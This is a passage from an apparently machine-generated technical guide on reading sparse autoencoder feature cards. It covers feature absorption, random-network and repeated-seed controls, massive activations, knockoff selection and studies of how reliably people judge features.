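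The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 in a layer 3 SAE fires on most tokens that start with S but not on " short", where feature 1085 fires instead, as it does on other forms of the word. Feature 1085's direction matches the model's direction for "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as feature 6510's does. But its activation on " short" is about five times as high, so it contributes about as much of that direction.

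To test whether this contribution mattered, the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter and ablated the active features one at a time. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer, but it had no significant effect after they removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction. So the model relied on feature 1085 for the letter, although a reader would probably label it just "the word 'short'".

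Chanin and colleagues then measured how often this happens across all 26 letters. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to read a token's first letter from the model's activity. They looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which the SAE's features for that letter were all silent. They counted such a token as absorbed if ablation showed that one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had a far larger effect than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

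They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features per token. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity under the same two conditions. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where the general feature fires weakly or several narrow features absorb it together. Absorption also can't be measured this way after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

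### SAE designs that reduce absorption

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested SAEs at the same time. For a series of sizes $m$, the first $m$ features have to reconstruct the activity without help from the others, and training minimises the sum of the errors:

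$$\sum_m \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

A general feature near the start of the list has to fire on "short", because the smaller SAEs don't include the narrow feature near the end that could fire instead.

On the first-letter test, with an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a comparable BatchTopK SAE, which lets the number of active features vary between tokens. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train and explained 70% of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE. Google DeepMind (2025) used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, its SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, and said that it fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope.

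In a newer method, Jin and colleagues add a training penalty for pairs of features with similar directions, based on their activations over a whole batch of text. The penalty lowered absorption compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but reconstructed the activity less well. The mathematical guarantee behind the penalty depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text and reports less absorption in SAEs for two models.

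Low sensitivity remains a problem in Matryoshka SAEs, where Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell with width. One possible reason is that the nesting protects a general feature only from narrower features in later groups. Two features in the same group always train together, so one can still absorb part of the other. Another possible reason is that misses have causes besides absorption. Researchers also still rely heavily on first letters to measure absorption, as *Tree SAE* (2026) does, because the right answer is known for every word. Success on spelling may not carry over to concepts such as deception.

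*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which a general "fruit" feature fires as it should but replaces the separate features for apples and pears. In their simplified model, this replacement gives a lower loss once the penalty per active feature reaches $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of specific concepts present and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each one.

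### Telling a real gap from a broad label

Two cases from Chanin and colleagues show the difference. In one SAE, the letter L has two features, one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens that start with a capital. If someone labelled the first feature "starts with L", it would miss every capital. These misses share an obvious property, so changing the label to "starts with lowercase l" removes them. The researchers call this feature splitting and don't consider it much of a problem. No similar correction works for feature 6510, because "starts with S, except 'short'" describes the result without explaining the exception.

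This suggests a way to investigate a miss:

1. Test the text with its full context. A feature that fires on the full text but not on the snippet has no gap there.
2. Collect several misses and look for something they share. If there is a common property, narrow the label to exclude it.
3. Test the narrower label on new texts. The old misses can't confirm it, because they were used to write it.
4. If misses remain, see which other features fire on them. A narrower feature that fires on exactly those words is a sign of absorption.
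5. Ablate that feature and check whether the model loses the general concept, as it did with the first letter of "short".

For the brain-sciences feature, the second step might suggest the label "conversations about learning neuroscience". If that label is correct, the feature should activate on new forum posts asking for books on the brain, but not on new research abstracts. If it also stayed silent on half of the forum posts, even the narrower label would not adequately describe when the feature activates.

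The last step, ablation, matters because it adds evidence that doesn't depend on the label's wording, which can always be narrowed until nothing contradicts it. It is also the hardest step for abstract concepts, since few have a test as simple as asking for a word's first letter.

### Putting silent texts on the card

The simplest remedy is to show a second column of texts beside the activating examples. Tian and colleagues print a feature's activating examples on the left and the newly generated texts on the right, and highlight the tokens where the feature should have fired but didn't. Readers can quickly see whether the texts on which the feature stayed silent resemble the activating examples. The invented feature at the start of this section would stay silent, on average, on about six of ten random texts containing the concept.

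Examples of text on which a feature is silent can also come from existing text. Turner and colleagues published snippets on which their features were silent, along with Claude's relevance ratings and its reasons for them. Software could instead find the silent snippets most similar to the top examples, which would avoid relying on a label. It takes less work to pick the tokens on which the feature fires most often and show places where it doesn't fire on them, as Bricken and colleagues did for the model that labelled their features.

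Some of these near-misses reveal a gap in the feature, and others show where the concept ends. On the invented cooking-temperature card, a recipe that lists 350 grams of flour but doesn't activate the feature would help a reader choose a narrow label. A panel containing only texts that don't activate the feature would make any feature look unreliable, so the card also needs to state how many similar texts the software checked and what share of them activated the feature.

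A card can reveal absorption only if it shows several features on the same text. Chanin and colleagues plot the activations of several features on each word in a list of words that start with S. Feature 6510 doesn't fire on "short", but feature 1085 does. Bussmann and colleagues built an interactive tree that links related features across SAEs of increasing width. In an SAE with 300 features, trained on a small model of children's stories, one feature fires on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own feature.

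The usual lists of related features may not include the feature that absorbs a case. That feature fires exactly where the general feature is silent, so a list based on firing together would tend to leave it out. A list based on direction might also miss it, since feature 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. A more reliable method is to list the features that are active on the token where the general feature is silent.

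## Comparing with random networks and repeated training runs

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted an SAE to an untrained language model, whose weights were still random numbers. One feature's three strongest examples all highlight the word "trainers", with activations of about 13, in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. On a feature card, this would look like a clear case of a feature for one word.

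A feature card with a clear pattern can reflect regularities in the text, such as a repeated word. It can also reflect SAE training, which fits sparse patterns to whatever activations it is given. Researchers need a control to find out how much the language model's own learning contributes.

### What a control has to hold fixed

A control is most informative if it changes one thing:

| What researchers change | Question |
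|---|---|
| They replace the language model's weights with random ones | Would an untrained model produce equally tidy cards? |
| They keep part of the SAE random | Does the SAE's training matter? |
| They train the SAE again from different starting weights | Would the same feature appear again? |

A difference between real and random features means little unless everything else stays the same, including the text, the SAE's design and width, the rule for selecting examples, and the language models that write and test the labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* treats the text, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label as separate sources of variation in the score.

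The random weights should also be about as large as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues tested Pythia with its original starting weights and with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, Pythia with the new weights behaved more like the trained model.

### The shuffled model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues made their control by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. This kept the values but destroyed the arrangement that training had produced. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense.

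The three measures they applied gave different answers:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability score | Higher median for the shuffled model's features |
| Human rubric | Higher scores for the real features |
| Predicting promoted tokens from the label | Median accuracy of 74% for real features and 50% for shuffled ones |

The automated score favoured the shuffled model because single-token features are easy to describe. Given a label such as "the token 'span'", a language model can predict the activations almost perfectly. The researchers counted a feature as single-token if the same token was the most active in all 20 examples from its top activation interval. The shuffled model had more of these features, and they often fired on the same token even in the weakest intervals. Among the remaining features, those from the real model scored higher, while those from the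 shuffled model scored about as low as polysemantic neurons.

The median can hide this. Suppose 60 of 100 shuffled features are single-token and score 0.9, while the other 40 score 0.2. Among 100 real features, 20 are single-token and score 0.85, while the other 80 score 0.6. The median is 0.9 for the shuffled features and 0.6 for the real ones, although the real ones score far higher among features that are not single-token.

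Predictions of promoted tokens fell to chance because the shuffling also scrambled the weights between the features and the output, so what triggered a feature had no connection with the tokens it promoted. Bricken and colleagues call this unsurprising, but it shows that regularities in the text alone can't account for the 74% result for real features.

The real features had an advantage under the rubric partly because it also includes points for promoted tokens. A perfect single-token feature with meaningless promoted tokens could score at most 11 out of 14 (3 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 3). Many other shuffled features scored 0.

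### Larger random networks

Heap and colleagues extended the comparison to five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features per token on 100 million tokens of text. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features and was used to run the fuzzing test. The researchers measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a correctly highlighted example ranks above an incorrectly highlighted one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

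Scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but random weights gave lower scores in the smallest. Scores were much lower at every size in another control, which kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The published cards for layers 0 and 4 of this control scored between 0.46 and 0.57, while the 16 cards from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99.

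The noise control suggests why random networks can produce tidy cards. Suppose the vectors entering a layer have the form $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of mostly zero values, such as which word is present, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

Although the directions change, the sparse list $\mathbf{z}$ stays the same, so an SAE can still find it. In small experiments, a random two-layer network even seemed to make its input sparser. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether random language models mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

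The trained and random models' features differed in a way that the average score did not show. The researchers calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is low if the activation falls on one token and higher if it is spread over many. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models, it tended to stay low, and features that fired on more varied tokens had worse labels. Only the trained model had features with both varied tokens and good labels. One such feature, in layer 20, fires on parts of surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and its label scored 0.90.

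Heap and colleagues say that the 2023 scores distinguished effectively between trained and random models. That is true of features that fire on several tokens, but not of the median.

*SAEBench* followed up by comparing SAEs for trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing for known concepts, but only slightly better on the automated interpretability score. The SAEs for the random model did better on a measure of whether removing the features for one category leaves other categories unaffected. A classifier applied directly to the models' activations was 94% accurate with the trained model and 84% with the random one, so a random network preserves a lot of information about its input text.

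SAEs may still find learned features in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also point out that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly. The "trainers" feature does respond to that word, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned it. Trained models also need to represent individual words, so a single-word feature isn't necessarily an artifact just because a random network has a similar one, though its card provides little evidence of learning.

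### Partly random autoencoders

The second kind of control keeps the trained language model and restricts the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they froze the encoder's directions and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

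The researchers report that their controls match fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 for the controls versus 0.90 for the SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 versus 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72). The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the closest matches generally come from the soft-frozen version, in which a direction can be 0.8 times its starting point plus 0.6 times a learned perpendicular direction. That version also trains the encoder freely, and the encoder determines a feature's examples.

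The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for someone reading cards, and it did much worse. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, which is still enough to give a researcher thousands of presentable cards. The examples from the restricted SAEs include features for kind words and for expressions about future deadlines, so a few attractive cards are poor evidence that an SAE has been trained well.

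### Training the same autoencoder again

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the model has one correct set of features, SAEs with different seeds should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs trained on identical data in the same order.

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so the researchers had to match the features of two SAEs before comparing them. They used an algorithm that pairs the features one-to-one and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

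Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Training more SAEs slowly increased the share of features that had a match. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features, and SAEs trained for longer shared a larger one. ReLU SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs.

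Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared features also had excellent cards. One unshared feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters in non-English words. Someone using only the second SAE might never learn that a feature like the first could exist.

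*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured this by training 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counting how often each feature in one SAE had a match in the other 95. It compared only decoder directions and used the same cut-off of 0.7. Chance matches are very unlikely at that level because GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 entries, and even the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with a given feature.

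About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Labels mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings. Removing a random group of stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

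An unstable feature can still lie in a region that reappears in other runs. Suppose a model uses a flat plane within its larger space of activity. One SAE might describe positions on the plane by north and east, and another by north-east and north-west. No direction in one set matches a direction in the other at a cut-off such as 0.75, but both sets describe the same plane. The researchers found that unstable features from different runs did lie in similar regions of this kind. In a test on artificial data, the SAE features for 20 known features that shared a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while those for the other 80 reappeared almost every time.

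The researchers also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but many labels still received high automated scores. Of the two measures, only stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one.

### Features with large ablation effects

In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reported that in seven of ten models, the features with the very largest ablation effects were less stable across training runs than random features, although stable features generally tend to matter more. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

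The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activity vector, often at the first token of a text. Because of them, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activity in the middle layers of these models lies along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction from one feature or several, and the combination differs between runs.

Suppose the dominant direction is the first coordinate and the SAE has to rebuild $(10, 0, 0)$. One run might use two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, each at an activation of 8.33. Their second coordinates cancel. Another run might use $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, which work equally well. The cosine similarity between any feature from the first run and any from the second is only 0.36, so they don't count as a match.

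Ablating one feature of the first pair changes the reconstruction to $(5, \pm 6.67, 0)$. The new error in the second coordinate can do a lot of damage, even though the model's activation had no component there. In four models, removing only this second kind of component reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage. A large ablation effect may therefore show that a feature was offsetting another feature in the same SAE, not that the model relies on it as a separate unit.

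These features make up only about 1% of the total, so the result is compatible with the finding that stable features matter more in general. The problem is also absent in some settings. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 87% and 92% of the top 50 reappeared. The problem did not occur with ReLU SAEs in any model tested, because they penalise total activation. In the example, the pair needs a total activation of 16.7, while a single feature along the dominant direction needs 10.

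One remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With an existing SAE, researchers can instead rank only the features that don't point even slightly along the dominant direction. This excluded less than 4% of the active features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 reappeared.

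### Knockoff variables

When researchers search through thousands of features, some will seem related to a concept by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses an existing statistical method to limit these false discoveries. The method gives each feature a "knockoff", an artificial variable that correlates with the other features much as the original does but adds no information about the concept.

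Enkhbayar took the 512 features with the highest average activation in an SAE for Pythia-70M and ran it on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. A classifier then predicted the labels from the features and their knockoffs together. Each feature's statistic $W_j$ is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. The method selects every feature with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

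$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

It selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The fraction stays within 0.1 only if at most 11 features had a value of −0.158 or lower.

The 10% limit applies to the average over many uses of the method, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false. The limit also depends on the knockoffs imitating the features accurately. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-curve distribution, which poorly describes activations that are never negative and often zero.

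"Real" in the title means only that a feature passed a test of whether it adds information about sentiment. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but a perfect Arabic-script feature would also fail on English film reviews, and one of two near-duplicates might fail because the other already supplies the information. A feature for the word "terrible" could pass even in a random network. The method suits someone looking for features related to a labelled concept, but it can't replace the other controls.

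### Which controls to show beside a card

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds alongside the SAE's reconstruction error. A card could report its own feature's stability and compare the label's score with those of random-network features that fire on a similar variety of tokens. With invented numbers, it might read, "Matched in 9 of 10 other runs. Label score 0.90; median for comparable random-network features 0.62." If the comparison didn't account for token variety, single-token features would dominate it.

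Even a few extra training runs help show which features reappear reliably. A feature that reappears half the time has about a 6% chance of appearing in all of four other runs, and about a 0.1% chance of appearing in all of ten. Whoever trains the SAE has to do the extra runs, but can calculate the figures for all the cards once. If someone chose the feature for its large ablation effect, the card should also state how closely its direction matches the dominant direction.

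A feature that passes both comparisons is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and its card is clearer than the cards normally obtained by running text through an untrained network. The feature may still have the wrong label or several meanings. The repeated runs also use the same text and SAE design, so a flaw such as feature absorption can reappear in all of them. A feature that fails the seed comparison may still respond reliably to what its label describes, as the Supreme Court citation feature does, but there is less reason to treat it as a basic unit of the model.

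## How reliably people judge features from cards

Researchers can test people's reading of feature cards by asking readers whether a feature makes sense, checking whether readers agree with one another, or having readers predict where the feature will activate on new inputs.

The three measures can give different results. Readers who saw only the 20 strongest examples of the invented knitting unit would probably call it interpretable and agree on the label "knitting patterns", but they would fail to predict most of its firings, which are on other topics.

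A reader's opinion that a feature makes sense is the weakest evidence, because nothing can prove it wrong. Two readers who both say yes may have different patterns in mind. Agreement between readers is better evidence if researchers compare their interpretations as well as their ratings, but a misleading card can give every reader the same wrong idea. A reader's prediction of when the feature will activate can be checked against its actual activations.

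Raw agreement also needs a correction for chance. If two readers each call 80% of features interpretable but choose them at random, they will still agree on 68% of the features (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

### Ratings by researchers

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) relied on ratings to evaluate 14 SAEs they had trained on attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Two of them together judged 30 random features from each SAE, leaving out features that almost never fired. The cards showed the top 20 examples, random examples from lower activation ranges, the promoted tokens, and the earlier tokens that contributed most to each activation.

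The two raters used fairly strict criteria, such as requiring a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and in the weaker ones. In GPT-2 Small, they found 60% to 97% of the features interpretable, depending on the layer, with an average of 80%.

With only 30 features per SAE, these percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 41% to 77% for the layer at 60% and 61% to 92% for a layer at 80%, so the two layers may not differ at all. The intervals account only for random variation in which features the raters drew. They don't account for overly generous ratings, which would make every percentage too high.

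Kissane and colleagues expected errors in both directions. The raters might have been overconfident about features that were polysemantic, or missed abstract features whose pattern is hard to spot on a card. Because the raters judged together, their results can't show how often two independent raters would have disagreed.

Two studies from a Google DeepMind team used more raters to compare SAE designs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tested Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma 7B. Half of the features came from Gated SAEs and half from standard ones.

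The raters saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE or layer each came from. The blinding was incomplete for Gemma's attention features, which they rated separately, so they knew which part of the model those came from. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was interpretable. They were instructed to give particular weight to the strongest examples, so a feature whose weaker examples were unclear could still get a "Yes".

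The analysis compared ratings by the same person for the same layer and part of the model, so a strict rater would lower the scores of both designs without affecting the difference between them. With "No" counted as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, Gated features scored an average of 0.13 higher than standard ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.060). The researchers concluded that Gated features were at least comparable to standard ones.

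They also found weak evidence that some raters called features interpretable more readily than others, and wrote of a "significant subjective component" in such ratings. The totals imply that only one person rated each feature, so the study could detect differences in strictness between raters but couldn't measure how much they agreed about a particular feature.

The second study, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), compared Gated and TopK SAEs with JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature fires only above a threshold learned during training. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, without knowing which design it came from. This time the cards included examples from the full activation range, and the raters judged whether the feature was "mostly monosemantic".

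The three designs received similar ratings. But with 135 ratings per design, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the study could only have detected a fairly large difference. It also couldn't have detected a bias that affected all three designs equally, such as a tendency for readers to see patterns that aren't there.

The best evidence, from studies covered earlier, suggests that how often people agree depends on the question. For example, the two researchers who checked descriptions of both ends of a feature agreed far more often on whether an explanation was plausible than on how the two ends were related.

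### Having people predict activations

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had people use their interpretations of SAE features to make predictions. The SAE came from an image-processing network, and the photographs were of birds. The researchers chose two of the most active features, one for branches and one for water.

For each feature, 21 participants saw five strongly activating photographs, each divided into a grid of 16 patches. Each patch showed the feature's activation as 0, 1 or 2, for low, medium or high. Participants wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then predicted the activation of every patch in ten more photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random. Participants took 25 minutes on average to complete the two features.

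The researchers excluded participants whose explanations were missing or very vague for both features, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". This left 16 people, most of whom had identified the branches and the water. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 would be perfect. Google's Gemma did the same task using written descriptions of the patches:

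| Feature | Participants' average | Standard deviation | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.88 |

Naming the concept was easier than predicting the activations. For the water feature, one participant noticed a difference in colour and texture between low and medium activations but couldn't tell medium from high. People can use a label such as "water" to predict where the feature will activate but not how strongly, and participants with the same label made quite different predictions.

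Participants also tended to predict activity where there was none. In six of the 20 test photographs, the feature was inactive on every patch. Only seven of the 16 participants recognised all or almost all of these cases, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. Two hand-picked features are too few to estimate how well people predict in general, but the results show that a correct label doesn't guarantee good predictions.

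Jin and colleagues, who developed the training penalty against feature absorption, ran a prediction test on text in June 2026 to find out whether GPT-5-mini could substitute for human judges. For each of 30 features, three people each read 15 activating snippets, wrote an explanation, and then marked which of 15 new texts should activate the feature. Each person made 450 predictions.

On average, people and GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 97.3% of the time, which is about 12 disagreements per person. This figure only measures agreement, so people may have been right more or less often than that. In the study's printed example, the feature responds to words for round shapes, and one of the new texts mentions the eleventh round of a racing season. If a person and GPT-5-mini both decide that this meaning of "round" doesn't count, their answers match whether or not the feature fires there.

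The test also made agreement easy. Most of the other texts in that example, such as one about Facebook and one about a Syrian mother, have nothing to do with shapes, so any reader who understood the explanation would rule them out.

### A high match rate with a lower correlation

The second figure from the same study looks less impressive. Scores based on people's answers correlated with scores based on GPT-5-mini's answers at 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

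A match rate can be high simply because most of the answers are "inactive". Suppose a person and a model answer 450 questions as follows:

| | Model says active | Model says inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says active | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Person says inactive | 6 | 420 | 426 |
| Total | 24 | 426 | 450 |

They match on 438 answers, or 97.3%. But someone who answered "inactive" every time without reading anything would match the model on 426 answers, or 94.7%. When either of them says "active", the other agrees only three times out of four. The correlation between the two sets of answers reflects this:

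$$\frac{18 \times 420 - 6 \times 6}{24 \times 426} \approx 0.74$$

These invented numbers reproduce both published figures, but they probably don't describe what happened. In the printed example, about a third of the texts mention a round shape, so "inactive" answers were much less dominant there. The published correlation compares scores (the proportion of correct predictions), while the table compares single answers.

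Scores can also have a modest correlation because they are all close together. For example, both readers might get all 15 answers right for nine of the 30 features and make the same two mistakes on another nine. On each of the remaining 12, one reader makes a single mistake and the other makes none, and each reader makes the mistake on six of them. The readers again disagree on 12 of 450 answers, so they match on 97.3%. The correlation between their scores is again 0.74, because a difference of one answer is large when every score lies between 13 and 15.

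Both figures are correct, but they are more informative with context. A match rate should be reported with the rate a reader could achieve by always giving the most common answer, and a correlation with the spread of the scores. To find out whether people understood the features, researchers also need to compare people's answers with the true activations.

### Earlier experiments with images

The most carefully controlled experiments on how well people interpret examples used image networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that activated one unit of a network very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly.

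Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people who saw no example images did little better. People were right 92% of the time with nine real photographs of each kind, and 82% of the time with synthetic images generated for the unit. In a second experiment, accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph, and it rose when people saw more photographs or also saw weakly activating ones. People with experience of such networks did no better than beginners.

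Participants' impressions poorly reflected how well they did. They disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were and rated them neutral on average, although the images clearly helped. The researchers were often surprised that participants had picked the right photograph. This is another reason to test people's predictions rather than ask for ratings, which can be too pessimistic as well as too generous.

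The 92% is close to an upper limit because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They took a strongly activating photograph and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

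Participants who saw example images were right about 66% to 68% of the time, whichever type of image they saw. Without examples, they were right 60% of the time. People can do better than guessing by assuming, for instance, that the main object in a photograph matters more than the sky behind it. The examples therefore added only six to eight percentage points, much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

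Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between extremes on a much larger scale, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. With real photographs, people were about 80% accurate for all nine networks, and newer or larger networks were no easier to interpret. The researchers warn that performance "breaks down dramatically" on harder tasks, so the 80% also comes from a favourable case.

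### What carries over to text

The percentages don't transfer to feature cards. These experiments tested units of image networks, most of which respond to every image to some degree, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on most text. People can also compare nine photographs at a glance, but they have to read snippets one by one. Expertise may matter more for feature cards, since someone who can't program would struggle to interpret a feature that responds to errors in code.

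The design of the experiments transfers well to text features, but for many of them the choice between extremes would be too easy. With the invented cooking-temperature feature from the section on reading a card, a reader who has only the vague label "cooking" would choose correctly every time between a snippet from a recipe and one from a court report. To choose between "preheat the oven to 350" and "for the bread dough, weigh out 350", the reader would need the narrower interpretation, cooking temperatures.

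Researchers could adapt the task with covered squares to text by deleting words. One group of readers would study a card, then see two copies of a new sentence, each missing a different word, and choose the copy on which the feature still fires. A second group would do the same without the card. The difference in accuracy between the groups would show how much the card helped beyond general knowledge of which words matter.

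The benefit of weakly activating photographs also supports the earlier suggestion to put silent texts on cards, provided that these resemble the active ones.

### Seeing patterns that aren't there

People often find patterns in unrelated examples. In the BERT study described earlier, at least one of the two readers found a pattern in 52% of the sets of random sentences, and each reader found a pattern in 33% on average. These rates are high enough to make a single reader's report of a pattern doubtful. The readers saw sentences without highlighted tokens, though, so the rate for feature cards could be higher or lower.

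Hiding where a card came from, or blinding, keeps raters from favouring the method they hope will win. It matters most when the raters work on the project, as they did in the study of attention layers. Anthropic's interval study blinded its single annotator, and the sensitivity study blinded the people who compared generated texts with real examples. But blinding doesn't stop raters from seeing patterns in random text, which they can do whether or not they know a card's source.

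**Decoy cards** address that tendency directly. Researchers can take one snippet from each of 20 unrelated features, keep the highlighting, and present the collection as a single card. Any common theme is then an accident. Suppose a reader calls a share $y$ of the real cards interpretable and a share $f$ of the decoys. If the reader never misses a real pattern, the share of real cards that have one is

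$$t = \frac{y - f}{1 - f}$$

With $y$ at 80% and $f$ at 33%, $t$ is about 70%. This estimate is too low if readers miss some real patterns.

Cards from an untrained network are unsuitable as decoys of this kind, because they often show a real pattern, like the one for the word "trainers", and a reader who finds it is right. The three rating studies used only trained SAEs, although *Jumping Ahead* included an SAE with random weights in its automated test, where it scored much worse than the trained ones but clearly above zero.

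Image researchers also add catch trials, which have an obvious answer, to identify people who aren't paying attention. But an attentive person can pass every catch trial and still read too much into the difficult cards.

Writing down predictions commits readers to a claim they can test. Kissane and colleagues did this for a feature with the proposed label "'board' is next because the text has already shown this word followed by 'board'". A rival explanation was that the feature fires whenever the model expects "board". To test this, they wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a "chalk", where "board" is the obvious next token. The feature did not fire until they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. Both results fit the proposed label, and the first rules out the rival explanation.

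**An option to answer "no pattern"** lets readers avoid inventing one. The two Google DeepMind studies offered "No" and "Maybe" as answers. Researchers also have to count such answers in their results. Chiaburu and colleagues excluded five of their 21 participants for vague or missing explanations, so their averages describe only people who thought they had found something. If the five excluded participants had made predictions with no correlation to the true activations, including them would lower the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.39 for branches and from 0.63 to 0.48 for water.

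## Working through thousands of features

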